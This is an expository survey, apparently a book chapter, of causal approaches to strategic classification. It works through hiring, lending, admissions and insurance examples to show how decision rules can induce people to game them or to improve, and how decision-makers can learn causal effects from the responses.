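| | Contributing builds skill (X → Y) | Skill leads to contributing (Y → X) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average skill | +0.6 | 0 |
| Expected skill at x contributions, before | 0.6x | 0.6x |
| Expected skill at x contributions, after | 0.6x | 0.6x − 0.6 |

The first graph gives a covariate shift. In the second graph, X is a collider (h → X ← Y), so P(Y|X) changes even though skill can't change. A company that kept using the old relation between X and Y would overestimate every applicant's skill by 0.6.

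### What people change, and what follows

Miller and colleagues split the problem into two models. The agent model predicts what people change. It is the best response from the lending case, written in terms of an action a, which a person with features x adds to those features at a cost c(a; x):

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\; h(x+a)-c(a;x),\qquad \Delta(x;h)=x+a^*$$

The causal model predicts what then happens to the outcome. It has one structural equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out.

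Since people choose their new features in light of their old ones, the outcome after the response is a counterfactual. The question is what skill this applicant would have had with features Δ(x; h), given that they started with x. To answer it, one first uses x to update the distribution of the noise terms, then sets the features to their new values and recomputes Y. The improvement that a model brings about is the average of this counterfactual outcome minus the average outcome before:

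$$I(h)=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{X:=\Delta(x;h)}(\{X=x\})\,\big]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

In the hiring example, I(h) is 0.6 under the first graph and 0 under the second. I(h) is the average treatment effect on the outcome, with exposure to the model as the treatment.

Miller and colleagues say that h incentivises improvement if I(h) is above zero and gaming otherwise. This division is crude because a model that nobody responds to, which has I(h) = 0, counts as incentivising gaming, as does one that makes applicants less skilled. I(h) is also an average, so it can be above zero even if some group got worse. The paper defines the same quantity for people with given features, which helps to detect this.

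The definition suggests a shortcut, which is to check whether the model uses features that cause the outcome. The shortcut fails, and Miller and colleagues give a small example to show why. It has two features, X and Z, with the graph X → Y → Z:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=Y+U_Z$$

All three noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. For the hiring case, let X be practice, Y skill and Z open-source contributions. The company scores applicants on contributions alone, so h(z) = z. Contributions have no effect on skill in this graph. The cost of an action is quadratic:

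$$c(a)=\tfrac12\,a^{\top}Ca,\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The best action is where the marginal cost Ca equals the marginal benefit, which is 0 for practice and 1 for contributions. Solving Ca = (0, 1) gives

$$a^*=C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Applicants raise practice by 1 and contributions by 2, and because practice causes skill, skill rises by 1. The model ignores practice, yet I(h) = 1. The reason is the −1 in the cost matrix, which makes the two changes cheaper together than apart. Adding 2 units of contributions costs 2 without extra practice but only 1 with an extra unit of it. Changing that entry changes the result, even though the graph and the model stay the same:

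| Cost matrix C | Practice | Contributions | Skill, I(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]: practice makes contributing cheaper | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]]: the costs are unrelated | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| [[2, 1], [1, 1]]: practice makes contributing dearer | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The last row could describe applicants who have a fixed number of free evenings and practice less so they can make more contributions. The graph shows that skill can change if practice does. Whether practice increases, decreases or stays the same depends on the costs.

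Old predictions can also become inaccurate even when applicants improve. For example, an applicant might start with x = 0 and z = 2. The gap between the two features is the sum of two equally variable noise terms, so the best guess is that half of it is skill, which gives an expected skill of 1. After responding under the first cost matrix, the applicant has x = 1, z = 4 and an expected skill of 2. Applying the old relation to the new features gives 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. Contributions have risen by more than skill explains, so the company would overestimate every applicant's skill by half a unit.

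If gaming and improvement are separate actions with a constant cost per unit, the role of costs is even plainer. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) takes as its starting point that in a one-off decision, no classifier can induce improvement if a unit of improvement costs more than a unit of gaming. It then considers people who go through a series of decisions, as in a career with several promotions. Their effective cost of improvement is only (1 − dr) times the original, where d measures how much they care about later stages and r how much of the improvement they keep. With d and r both at 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so an employer may be able to induce improvement even if it costs up to about 2.8 times as much as gaming. (Field experiments, a later case, give some measured costs.)

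### Why good incentives require the arrows

Miller and colleagues cite a study which found that employers who rewarded punctuality did not raise productivity, though it sounds plausible that they would. Their main theorem gives a general reason why such schemes are hard to design.

In the *good incentives problem*, a designer who knows the joint distribution of features and outcome and the cost of every action must find a model with I(h) > 0, or report failure if there is none. The two hiring graphs show that this information isn't enough. Suppose applicants can change only their contributions. The joint distribution and the costs are the same under both graphs, so any procedure that uses only these must give the same answer in both. But the right answer under X → Y is a model that rewards contributions, and under Y → X it is to report failure.

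The theorem extends this to graphs with many variables. It starts from the graph's skeleton, which shows which variables have an arrow between them but not which way it points. Suppose someone had an oracle, a procedure that solves every good incentives problem correctly. They could then find the direction of every arrow, with one call to the oracle per arrow:

1. Pick a connected pair, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, and treat Xⱼ as the outcome.
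2. Make changes to Xᵢ free, and changes to anything else so expensive that nobody would make them.
3. Ask the oracle for a model that improves Xⱼ.

If the arrow runs from Xⱼ to Xᵢ, changing Xᵢ cannot affect Xⱼ, because that would require a path from Xᵢ back to Xⱼ, which would create a cycle. The oracle must then report failure. If the arrow runs from Xᵢ to Xⱼ, some change to Xᵢ raises Xⱼ, and the oracle must return a model. The proof has to show that a suitable model exists, which is difficult because the best new value of Xᵢ may depend on the old one, and the person has overwritten the old value before the model is applied. Miller and colleagues therefore add an exact copy of Xᵢ that is too hard to change. The copy keeps the old value, so the model can use it to reward only the right new value.

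The theorem assumes that features have bounded values and that there are no unobserved confounders. Enthusiasm for programming would be such a confounder if it led people both to contribute and to become skilled. The theorem also assumes that for every arrow V → W, some change to V raises the average of W. This fails if Y = εX, where ε has mean zero and is independent of X, because X then affects how widely Y varies but not its average. Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for additive noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, provided that every connection in the graph shows up as a dependence in the data.

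"As hard as finding the arrows" is a weaker claim than it may sound. Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se", since only the usual limits on what data can reveal prevent causal modelling. Past data alone can sometimes show which way an arrow points, for instance when the equations are linear and the noise isn't normal. An employer can also run an experiment, or learn from how applicants respond to successive models, as the next case describes. The reduction also needs an oracle that works for any outcome and any costs, including the artificial ones in step 2. A real employer has one outcome and one set of costs, and may need to know about only one arrow. It could even succeed by luck, like the company that scored contributions and got more practice. The theorem rules out a general method that works from past records without ever taking a position on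 what causes what.

Several papers on strategic classification assume that an action costs more the more it raises a person's true qualification, and that actions which don't raise it are free. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data would also reveal every arrow in the causal graph. In a linear example, the costs of raising and lowering each feature by one unit are enough to show the direction of its effect on the outcome. The feature has no effect if both are free, a positive effect if raising it has a cost, and a negative effect if lowering it does. Choosing a cost function of this kind therefore means deciding which features are causal.

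### Effects passed between features

The middle row of the cost table above, where costs are unrelated and nobody practises more, depends on a simplification. In Miller and colleagues' agent model, a person's new features are exactly x + a, so an extra unit of practice doesn't change contributions unless the applicant also puts effort into raising them. But in the graph X → Y → Z, practice builds skill and skill leads to contributions. An applicant who expected this effect would put one unit of effort into practice and one into contributions. Contributions would rise by 2, and skill by 1 instead of 0.

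Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, build these knock-on effects into the response. Algorithmic recourse is advice to people who have received an unfavourable decision about what to change to get a better one. The model is a linear score, h(x) = wᵀx, and the action a is now direct effort on each feature. The matrix A holds the weights of the arrows, so that Aᵢⱼ is the direct effect of feature i on feature j. Squaring A gives the effects along paths of two arrows, cubing it gives paths of three, and so on. The *feature contribution matrix* adds them all up:

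$$G_x=I+A+A^2+\dots+A^{d-1},\qquad \Delta x=G_x^{\top}a$$

Here d is the number of features. The sum stops because no path in an acyclic graph can have more than d − 1 arrows.

Suppose the company records practice, contributions and a coding-test score, in that order. A unit of practice directly adds 0.5 to contributions and 0.2 to the test score, and a unit of contributions adds 0.4 to the test score. Then

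$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0.2\\0&0&0.4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.4\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.4 at the top right is the total effect of practice on the test score. It is the sum of the direct effect, 0.2, and the effect through contributions, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

With a quadratic cost aᵀCa/κ, where a larger κ makes every change cheaper, the best action is

$$a^*=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w$$

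Let κ = 2, and let the company hire on the test score alone, so w = (0, 0, 1). Suppose that a unit of practice raises skill by 0.5 and that the other two features don't affect skill.

| Cost weights (practice, contributions, test) | Direct effort | Total change in features | Score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 1.32 | +1.32 | +0.2 |
| 0.2, 1, 2 | 2, 0.4, 0.5 | 2, 1.4, 1.46 | +1.46 | +1 |

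The company would see nearly the same rise in test scores in both rows, but skill improves five times as much when practice is easy. Contributions also rise by more than the effort applicants put into them, because part of the rise comes from practice.

Avasarala and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with credit data. In one set of runs, people could not directly change the feature at the end of the graph. That feature was savings in a semi-synthetic loan data set with seven features, and the credit limit in records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. Both still changed substantially because people changed features upstream of them.

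They also ask what happens if the decision-maker keeps retraining. Each new model changes people's features, which changes the next training set. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it has induced gives the same model back. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

$$\kappa<\frac{\gamma}{\beta\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\lVert G_x\rVert^2\lVert C^{-1}\rVert+\lVert G_x\rVert\,\lVert C^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert G_y\rVert$$

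Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, β limits how quickly its gradient can change, and G_y gives the total effect of effort on the outcome. The norms measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Λ is large when changes take little effort or have strong downstream effects, and the condition then allows less responsiveness.

The condition is far too strict to be a useful guide, because it guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001 on both data sets. Retraining on the Taiwan data converged within a few rounds at every value of κ tried, but on the semi-synthetic data it converged only for small values and failed at 5, 10 and 15. Avasarala and colleagues correctly call the failures consistent with the theory, but success would have been equally consistent with it. Taking small gradient steps instead of refitting fully each time gave slower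 but steadier progress on both data sets. The stable models were close to the best ones that a random search could find, and their advantage over a model that ignored the response grew with κ.

The experiments included no responses from real clients. The researchers assumed the shape of each graph and estimated its weights by regressing each feature on its supposed causes. The printed outcome formula for the semi-synthetic data probably contains a sign error, because it gives typical clients a lower score when they have more income and savings, although higher scores are meant to be better. The larger limitation, which Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method needs the causal graph as an input, and Miller and colleagues' theorem implies that finding the graph is the hard part.

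### Applicants who do not know the model or the graph

Most job applicants don't know the weights of a screening model, and many are unsure whether a course will improve their test scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses the same contribution matrix but assumes that people have incomplete information. Each person knows which features affect which, and how far they fall short of the threshold. Their beliefs about the strength of the arrows, the weights of the model, or both follow a normal distribution. They look for the least burdensome effort that will get them over the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

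With full information and costs proportional to effort, it is enough to work on a single feature, the one with the highest total effect on the score per unit of cost. Uncertainty can make people spread their effort even then, for the same reason that investors diversify. For another common cost, the ordinary length of the effort vector, Efthymiou and colleagues derive a formula that holds when the uncertainties about different features are unrelated:

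$$e_f\;\propto\;\frac{\mu_f}{k_1+k_2\,\sigma_f^2}$$

Here e_f is the effort on feature f, μ_f is its expected total effect on the score, σ_f² is the variance of that effect in the person's beliefs, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, a feature with variance 3 gets a quarter of the effort of an equally promising feature with variance 0. A company that keeps its model vague may therefore push applicants towards whatever they feel sure about, perhaps polishing a CV rather than learning a language. If people are too uncertain, no amount of effort gives them the probability they want. If they are unsure of both the model and the arrows, finding the best effort becomes a non-convex problem, which has no efficient general solution.

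In this causal model, deploying h affects features only through what people believe about h, so a company that replaced h without anyone noticing would cause no strategic response.

Efthymiou and colleagues use heart disease as a case study, with eight risk factors that people can change. Four are habits (alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking), and four are conditions that a doctor can measure (diabetes, high blood lipids, high blood pressure and obesity). The classifier uses only the conditions, because patients misreport their habits. The simulated patients still put much of their effort into habits, because habits affect the conditions. When the classifier uses only blood pressure and patients have no uncertainty about the classifier, they put 0.84 units of effort into diet and 0.86 into smoking for every unit they put into lowering blood pressure directly. As their uncertainty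 grows, they put a smaller share of their effort into habits. Each habit affects several conditions, so a patient who is unsure how the classifier weighs the conditions is even less sure how much changing a habit would improve their result.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Efthymiou and colleagues took the arrow weights from a survey that asked experts how strongly they agreed that each link was causal. They rescaled the answers to between 0 and 1 and used them as effect sizes. A weight of 0.84 therefore means that experts were fairly confident that diet affects blood pressure, but the effect could still be small.

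### Assuming that the old relation holds

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing the graph by assuming that P(Y|X) stays the same when people change their features, as in the covariate-shift graph for loans. It assumes this for every feature, without separating causal from non-causal ones. It also assumes that the chance of a good outcome never falls when a feature rises, and that raising each feature has a constant cost per unit. People close enough to the threshold then raise the one feature that adds most to their score per unit of cost, and stop exactly at the threshold.

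The paper's most useful result is for a decision-maker who can't estimate how outcomes will change. It compares the linear classifier that would be best if nobody responded with the one that would be best if all responses were gaming. When responses bring improvement of the kind the paper assumes, the second classifier's error is never higher than the first's.

Suppose a company hires applicants whose score on a single feature reaches a threshold. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an applicant's chance of being good at the job equals their initial score, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.3 to pass. If nobody responded, the best threshold would be 0.5. If all responses were gaming, which raises the score but not the chance of being good at the job, the best threshold would be 0.8, because only people who started at 0.5 or above can reach it. If raising the score raises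 that chance equally, a threshold of 0.5 gives an error of 29.5 per cent and a threshold of 0.8 gives 20.5 per cent. With gaming, the errors are 34 and 25 per cent. A company that cares only about accuracy can therefore choose 0.8 in this example without knowing which graph is right.

The theorem doesn't help a company that wants its applicants to improve. It assumes that raising any feature makes an applicant better, or at least never worse, so the company could reward whichever feature is easiest to raise. But if skill leads people to contribute and contributing doesn't build skill, rewarding contributions would produce more contributions without more skill. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes causal features from spuriously correlated ones. It finds that classifiers that exploit spurious correlations risk gaming, while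 causal features keep the error bounded as the distribution changes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained a classifier that anticipates improvement and tested it on four real data sets and a synthetic one. On census data about income, its error was 6.4 per cent, compared with 19.5 for a method that anticipates only gaming and 40.6 for an ordinary support vector machine. Of the 2,640 people who changed their features in response to the classifier, 2,310 went from a bad outcome to a good one. But the researchers simulated these responses and drew the new outcomes from a relation estimated on old data, so they assumed that changing features changes outcomes. The theorem about the two best classifiers also need not hold for trained ones. On law-school data, the gaming-only method had an error of 30.1 per cent and the support vector machine 5.3, possibly because the researchers reweighted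 the classes to deal with a severe imbalance.

### Whether gaming is wrong

"Gaming" is a technical term, but it also implies wrongdoing. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. The causal graph can show that a response changed the prediction without changing the outcome, but not that the person did anything wrong.

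A screening model might reject a qualified engineer because their CV lacks certain keywords. If the engineer adds the keywords and gets an interview, this is gaming by the causal definition, because their skill hasn't changed, but it corrects the company's mistake. The same edit could also get an unqualified applicant an interview, which would be a new mistake, yet I(h) is zero in both cases.

The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming much as Miller and colleagues do, as altering a proxy without changing what it stands for, but they defend some of it. They write that people who game range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) quote this in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, a study of tweets about Twitter's algorithm. They found that users tried to steer the algorithm for many reasons, such as reaching a wider audience or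 managing a community's boundaries. Some of these attempts were troubling or unjust to other users, but Burrell and colleagues consider many of them legitimate and argue that having some control over such systems is a matter of dignity.

Other definitions of gaming depend on the operator's view. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe it as seeking "a better outcome than intended by the system's design", so what counts depends on the designer's intentions. Sax and Wang point out that these intentions can be convenient for companies, which cite the threat of gaming as a reason to keep their systems secret, while some sell customers help with doing it. One of their examples is a paid service that explains to consumers how their FICO credit score works. Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* reports similar research on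 social media, which found that platforms' rules against manipulation seem to reflect their power and commercial interests more than any coherent idea of what manipulation is.

What counts as "improvement" also depends on a judgement, because someone has to choose Y. If a company defines a good employee as one who never refuses overtime, applicants who become more compliant count as improved. A change can also raise Y but still be the wrong one to encourage. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, which affects the risk of heart disease. Lowering it with drugs is a real improvement in the causal sense, but a doctor may prefer that patients change their diet, because the drugs can have serious side effects. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker list the desirable features separately from the causal graph.

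## University admissions: learning causal effects from applicants' responses

The software company could not tell from its records whether open-source contributions build skill, but it could find out by changing its model. If it begins to reward contributions and applicants make more of them, average skill will rise only if contributing builds skill. The theorem that finding good incentives is as hard as finding the causal arrows applies only to learning from past records. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, avoid this limit by letting the decision-maker publish a series of rules and observe how people respond. Each new rule is an intervention on the deployment node h.

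Unobserved confounders make it harder to learn how test scores affect college grades. Family background, for example, affects both. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows how a university can still learn this effect from changes in its own admission rule.

### The rule as an instrument

Their graph has one chain and one fork:

$$h\to \text{effort}\to X\to Y,\qquad X\leftarrow \text{background}\to Y$$

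X stands for the recorded features, such as high-school grades and scores on the SAT, a standardised US admission test. Y is the student's grade average (GPA) at college. The university observes h, X and Y, but not effort or background. Background, which applicants can't change, determines what an applicant would score without studying, how much a given effort raises the score, and how well the applicant would do at college with given scores.

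An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable that changes a cause without being related to the outcome in any other way. The published rule is an instrument for X if it meets three conditions:

1. It affects the features.
2. It affects the outcome only through the features.
3. It is independent of the unobserved background.

The first condition holds when applicants study for whatever the rule rewards. The university can help meet the third by choosing its rules at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Harris and colleagues consider the first two conditions satisfied by design, but the second is a substantial assumption. It fails if preparing for the test also teaches unrecorded study habits that help at college. The third fails even with random rules if people see the rule before deciding whether to apply, because a rule that rewards test scores may attract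 applicants from different backgrounds than another rule would.

### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the university records only a test score x, in hundreds of points, and its rule gives each applicant wx. An applicant with baseline score b who makes effort a gets x = b + a, at a cost of a²/2. The best response maximises w(b + a) − a²/2, so a = w. College GPA is

$$y=\beta x+o$$

where β is the true effect of 100 points and o is the direct contribution of background. Let β = 0.1. Half the applicants are disadvantaged, with b = 8 and o = 0.5, and half are advantaged, with b = 10 and o = 1.5. The university randomly assigns half of each group a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3.

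| Background | Weight w | Test score | College GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| disadvantaged | 1 | 900 | 1.4 |
| disadvantaged | 3 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| advantaged | 1 | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| advantaged | 3 | 1,300 | 2.8 |

An ordinary regression of GPA on test scores gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\beta+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,o)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=0.1+\frac{0.5}{2}=0.35$$

This is three and a half times the true effect, because high scorers are more often advantaged. More data would not help, since the second term doesn't shrink as the number of applicants grows.

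Two-stage least squares uses only the differences that the rule creates. First, regress the score on the weight. The average score rises from 1,000 to 1,200 points as w goes from 1 to 3, a slope of 1 (in hundreds of points). Then regress GPA on the weight. Average GPA rises from 2.0 to 2.2, a slope of 0.1. Dividing the second slope by the first gives

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(w,x)}=\beta+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,o)}{\mathrm{Cov}(w,x)}=0.1$$

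The error term is zero because the university assigned the weights independently of background. With several features, the first slope becomes a matrix and the university multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing, so it has to vary the weights in as many independent directions as there are features.

Harris and colleagues caution that their model assumes applicants know the rule fully and respond rationally, with quadratic costs, but the estimate depends on these assumptions less than they suggest. The derivation above needs a linear outcome and a rule that changes average scores, but the changes don't have to be best responses.

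### The admissions experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on a public data set of 1,000 students' SAT scores, high-school GPAs and college GPAs. They set the true effect on college GPA to zero for SAT scores and 0.5 for high-school GPA. Disadvantaged applicants had an average baseline SAT score of 800 and high-school GPA of 1.8, compared with 1,000 and 2.2 for advantaged applicants. Disadvantaged applicants also started with a lower college GPA and gained less from the same effort. Each applicant faced a rule with randomly drawn weights.

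The two-stage estimate, averaged across ten runs of 5,000 applicants each, converged to the true effects. Its error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of applicants. Ordinary regression converged instead to an estimate that 100 extra SAT points raise college GPA by about 0.05 points, although the researchers had built the data so that SAT scores had no effect.

The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the applicants' responses were simulated. The simulated rules were also extreme. Harris and colleagues suggest that a university could make slight random changes to a reasonable rule, but in the experiment they drew the SAT weight from such a wide distribution that it was negative for more than a third of applicants, which means a lower SAT score would have raised their predicted GPA.

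Knowing the true effects also matters for fairness. If SAT scores don't affect college grades but advantaged applicants can raise them more easily, a rule that rewards SAT scores gives different predictions to equally prepared applicants. Harris and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. A rule that uses the true effects gives similar predictions to applicants with similar causal features and a similar ability to improve them.

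### Improvement, accuracy and true effects

Shavit and colleagues consider three goals a decision-maker might have: learning the true effects, improving people's outcomes, and making accurate predictions after people have responded. In their model, people can also change features that the decision-maker doesn't record, and the three goals can then require different rules.

They illustrate this with a car insurer that records whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving make accidents less costly, and each unit of either has an effect of 1. Customers can buy a car, which makes them drive two units more defensively to protect it, and can learn to ride a motorcycle, which makes them drive two units less defensively. Minivan drivers already tend to drive defensively, often because they are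 parents.

| Feature rewarded | Response | Change in outcome | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| owning a car | buy a car, drive more carefully | +2 | improvement |
| driving a minivan | none | 0 | accuracy |
| motorcycle licence | learn to ride, drive less carefully | 1 − 2 = −1 | true effects |

The rule based on the true effects of the recorded features is the one that makes customers worse drivers.

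Shavit and colleagues give a simple method for improving the average outcome. The insurer publishes a rule that rewards nothing, then a rule that rewards each recorded feature in turn, and measures the average outcome each time. With three features this takes four rounds, and the changes from the first round are +2, 0 and −1. The best rule has weights in those proportions, so it rewards car ownership and penalises motorcycle licences. If the squared weights may sum to at most 1, it improves the average outcome by √5, or about 2.24. The insurer doesn't need to know that defensive driving matters or how many unrecorded features there are.

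Accuracy is harder to optimise. The prediction error is the sum of the error on people before they respond to the model and the error in predicting how their responses change the outcome, and this sum can have several local minima. Shavit and colleagues can minimise it efficiently if the model that best fits the original data overestimates the effect of people's responses.

They can estimate the true effects only if the decision-maker records every feature that affects the outcome. Their algorithm looks for a rule that makes applicants' features more informative, then runs an ordinary regression on the resulting data. They write that in this case the true coefficients serve all three goals, but their formula contradicts this for the goal of improving outcomes. Suppose two features have equal true coefficients, but one responds four times as strongly to a given weight. The rule that improves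 outcomes most then gives that feature four times the weight of the other.

Unrecorded features that people can change also break the instrumental-variable method. Rewarding car ownership raises ownership by 1 and the outcome by 2, so the two-stage estimate of the effect of owning a car would be 2, but the true effect is 0. The estimate is wrong because the rule also affects the outcome through defensive driving, which violates the second condition. Harris and colleagues note that their own model suits admissions, where socioeconomic background is hard to change, and that Shavit and colleagues' model suits car insurance.

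### Learning by retraining

In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) show that a university may learn the true effects just by refitting its model as new data arrive. In their example, high-school grades and the make of car parents drive to the visit day both predict success at university in past records, but only grades affect it.

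In the extreme case, the two features are equal for every past student on some common scale. A regression then fits the records equally well whether it puts all the weight on grades, all of it on cars, or splits it in any proportion. Suppose the university splits the weight evenly. Renting a better car is easier than getting better grades, so applicants rent better cars, and the new records contain students with impressive cars and ordinary grades. Only a model with zero weight on cars fits both the old and the new records, so the university's next rule gives weight only to grades.

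In the model, each person has a fixed budget and a constant cost per unit of change, so they spend everything on the one feature with the highest weight per unit of cost. Because people change one feature at a time, the correlations between features break down. Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeated least-squares regression recovers all the true effects, as long as the university chooses suitably between models that fit equally well. The guarantee for a feature gets stronger as more people change it.

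This requires that nothing unobserved affects both features and outcome. In the test-score example, a regression on data from a single rule gives an estimated effect of 0.6 per 100 points. Pooling the data from both rules reduces the estimate to 0.35, which is closer to the true effect of 0.1 but still biased.

| | Unobserved causes of the outcome | How people respond | What the decision-maker can learn |
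|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | background that people can't change, which may also affect features | some gain more than others from the same effort | effects of recorded features |
| Shavit and colleagues | features that people can change | everyone who responds makes the same change | the rule that improves outcomes most; true effects only if every relevant feature is recorded |
| Bechavod and colleagues | only noise that averages zero at any feature values | each person changes one feature | effects of recorded features |

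All three papers assume linear rules and linear effects on the outcome.

### Grades only for admitted applicants

Harris and colleagues simulate a university that observes every applicant's college GPA. A real university observes it only for the students it admits, just as a lender observes repayment only for approved borrowers. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) adds a node for admission, with arrows from the rule and from the features, which makes admission a collider. Analysing only admitted students conditions on admission. Because the features carry information about background, this opens a path between the rule and background, so the two are no longer independent among them and the rule isn't a valid instrument.

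In the test-score example, selective admission can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the university admits everyone who scores at least 1,000. With a weight of 1, only advantaged applicants reach this score, and the admitted students average 1,100 points and a GPA of 2.6. With a weight of 3, everyone gets in, and the averages are 1,200 points and a GPA of 2.2. Every applicant who faced the higher weight earned better grades than they would have with the lower one, but the two-stage estimate is (2.2 − 2.6)/1 = −0.4 per 100 points, so higher test scores seem to lower college grades.

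Vo and colleagues fix this by keeping the mix of admitted students the same while changing how hard applicants try. The university admits applicants by rank instead of by a fixed score, and compares two rules whose weights are multiples of each other. If everyone responds to a rule in the same way, multiplying the weights by a positive number changes everyone's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and students from the same backgrounds get in. If the university admits the top half in the example, it takes the advantaged applicants under both weights. Their average score rises from 1,100 to 1,300 and their GPA from 2.6 to 2.8, which gives the correct effect of 0.1.

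Each pair of rules yields one equation, so a university that uses several features needs several pairs whose differences point in different directions. It then regresses the differences in average GPA on the differences in average features. This method assumes that all applicants convert effort into scores equally well, which Harris and colleagues did not need to assume. If advantaged applicants gain more from the same effort, a higher weight can change the ranking and reintroduce the bias.

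With several colleges, each applicant responds to all of their rules at once and enrols at no more than one, so no college can keep its own mix of students constant while the others change their rules. Vo and colleagues propose that colleges agree to scale their rules in the same rounds. In their simulations, the instrumental-variable method stayed biased even with a single college, while the new method converged to the true effects. With two colleges, the new method converged to the true effects only if the colleges coordinated. When a third college joined two that were already coordinating, the estimates improved for all three.

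Selection also changes which admissions rule is best for a college. A college that cares about the grades of the students it admits must balance picking strong applicants against encouraging applicants to improve. In the simulation with one college, the best rule gave an average GPA of 2.530, slightly higher than the 2.511 from a rule based on the true effects.

### Recovering the whole graph

The methods so far assume that features come before the outcome and estimate how strongly the features affect it. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) uses repeated deployment to find the direction of every arrow. Its example is a PhD programme that can't observe applicants' research ability when it admits them. Mathematics courses improve research ability, while recommendation letters and early papers result from it.

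For two variables, such as the software company's contributions and skill, one deployment is enough to tell the two possible causal graphs apart, because the variables' earlier relation still holds under one graph but not under the other.

The simplest algorithm publishes one rule per feature, and each rule rewards only that feature. Applicants respond by changing the feature and perhaps its causes, but never its effects. The algorithm first looks for a variable at the top of the graph. If the distributions of a variable's neighbours, conditional on that variable, are the same as before anyone responded, all its arrows must point away from it. The algorithm sets that variable aside and repeats the test on the rest, controlling for the ancestors it has already found.

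This requires that the effort of changing several features is the sum of the effort for each, and that a small first change to any feature takes almost no effort. Otherwise, rewarding a feature might not lead anyone to change it. A second algorithm drops the condition on small changes and works from the bottom of the graph. It rewards the part of a feature that can't be predicted from its neighbours. If the feature doesn't affect any others, applicants can raise this score only by changing that feature, so the averages of the other features stay the same. This algorithm takes up to n(n − 1)/2 deployments for n features, so ten features could require 45 deployments, compared with 10 for the first algorithm.

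When effects and costs are linear, the programme may be unable to recover the graph, for instance because people can't change most features. Yan and colleagues show that it can still find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and improvement in at most 2n deployments, without knowing the graph.

Both graph-finding algorithms assume that applicants know the causal graph and that the programme knows which variables are connected. The programme also needs data from a time when nobody was responding to a rule. Most importantly, the algorithms assume that there are no unobserved common causes. In the test-score example, students with 1,100 points have an average GPA of 2.6 under the lower weight and 1.6 under the higher one. The first algorithm would treat this change as evidence that grades cause test scores and draw the arrow backwards.

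### What experiments cost applicants

Each deployment is a real admission round, so the number of deployments understates the burden of these methods. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods substantially reduce accuracy while the decision-maker is exploring. They recommend the methods more for outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, than for long-term professional success. A university may have to wait a year or more for college grades. It could save time by trying all the rules at once on separate groups, but applicants in the same year would then face different standards.

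Rules that reward a single feature are especially hard to defend. Bechavod and colleagues prefer retraining because a bank would not want to ignore most of a customer's data just to learn which features matter. Some test rules also do harm. In Shavit and colleagues' example, an insurer rewards motorcycle licences, which makes its customers worse drivers, and this is how it learns that the rule was a mistake.

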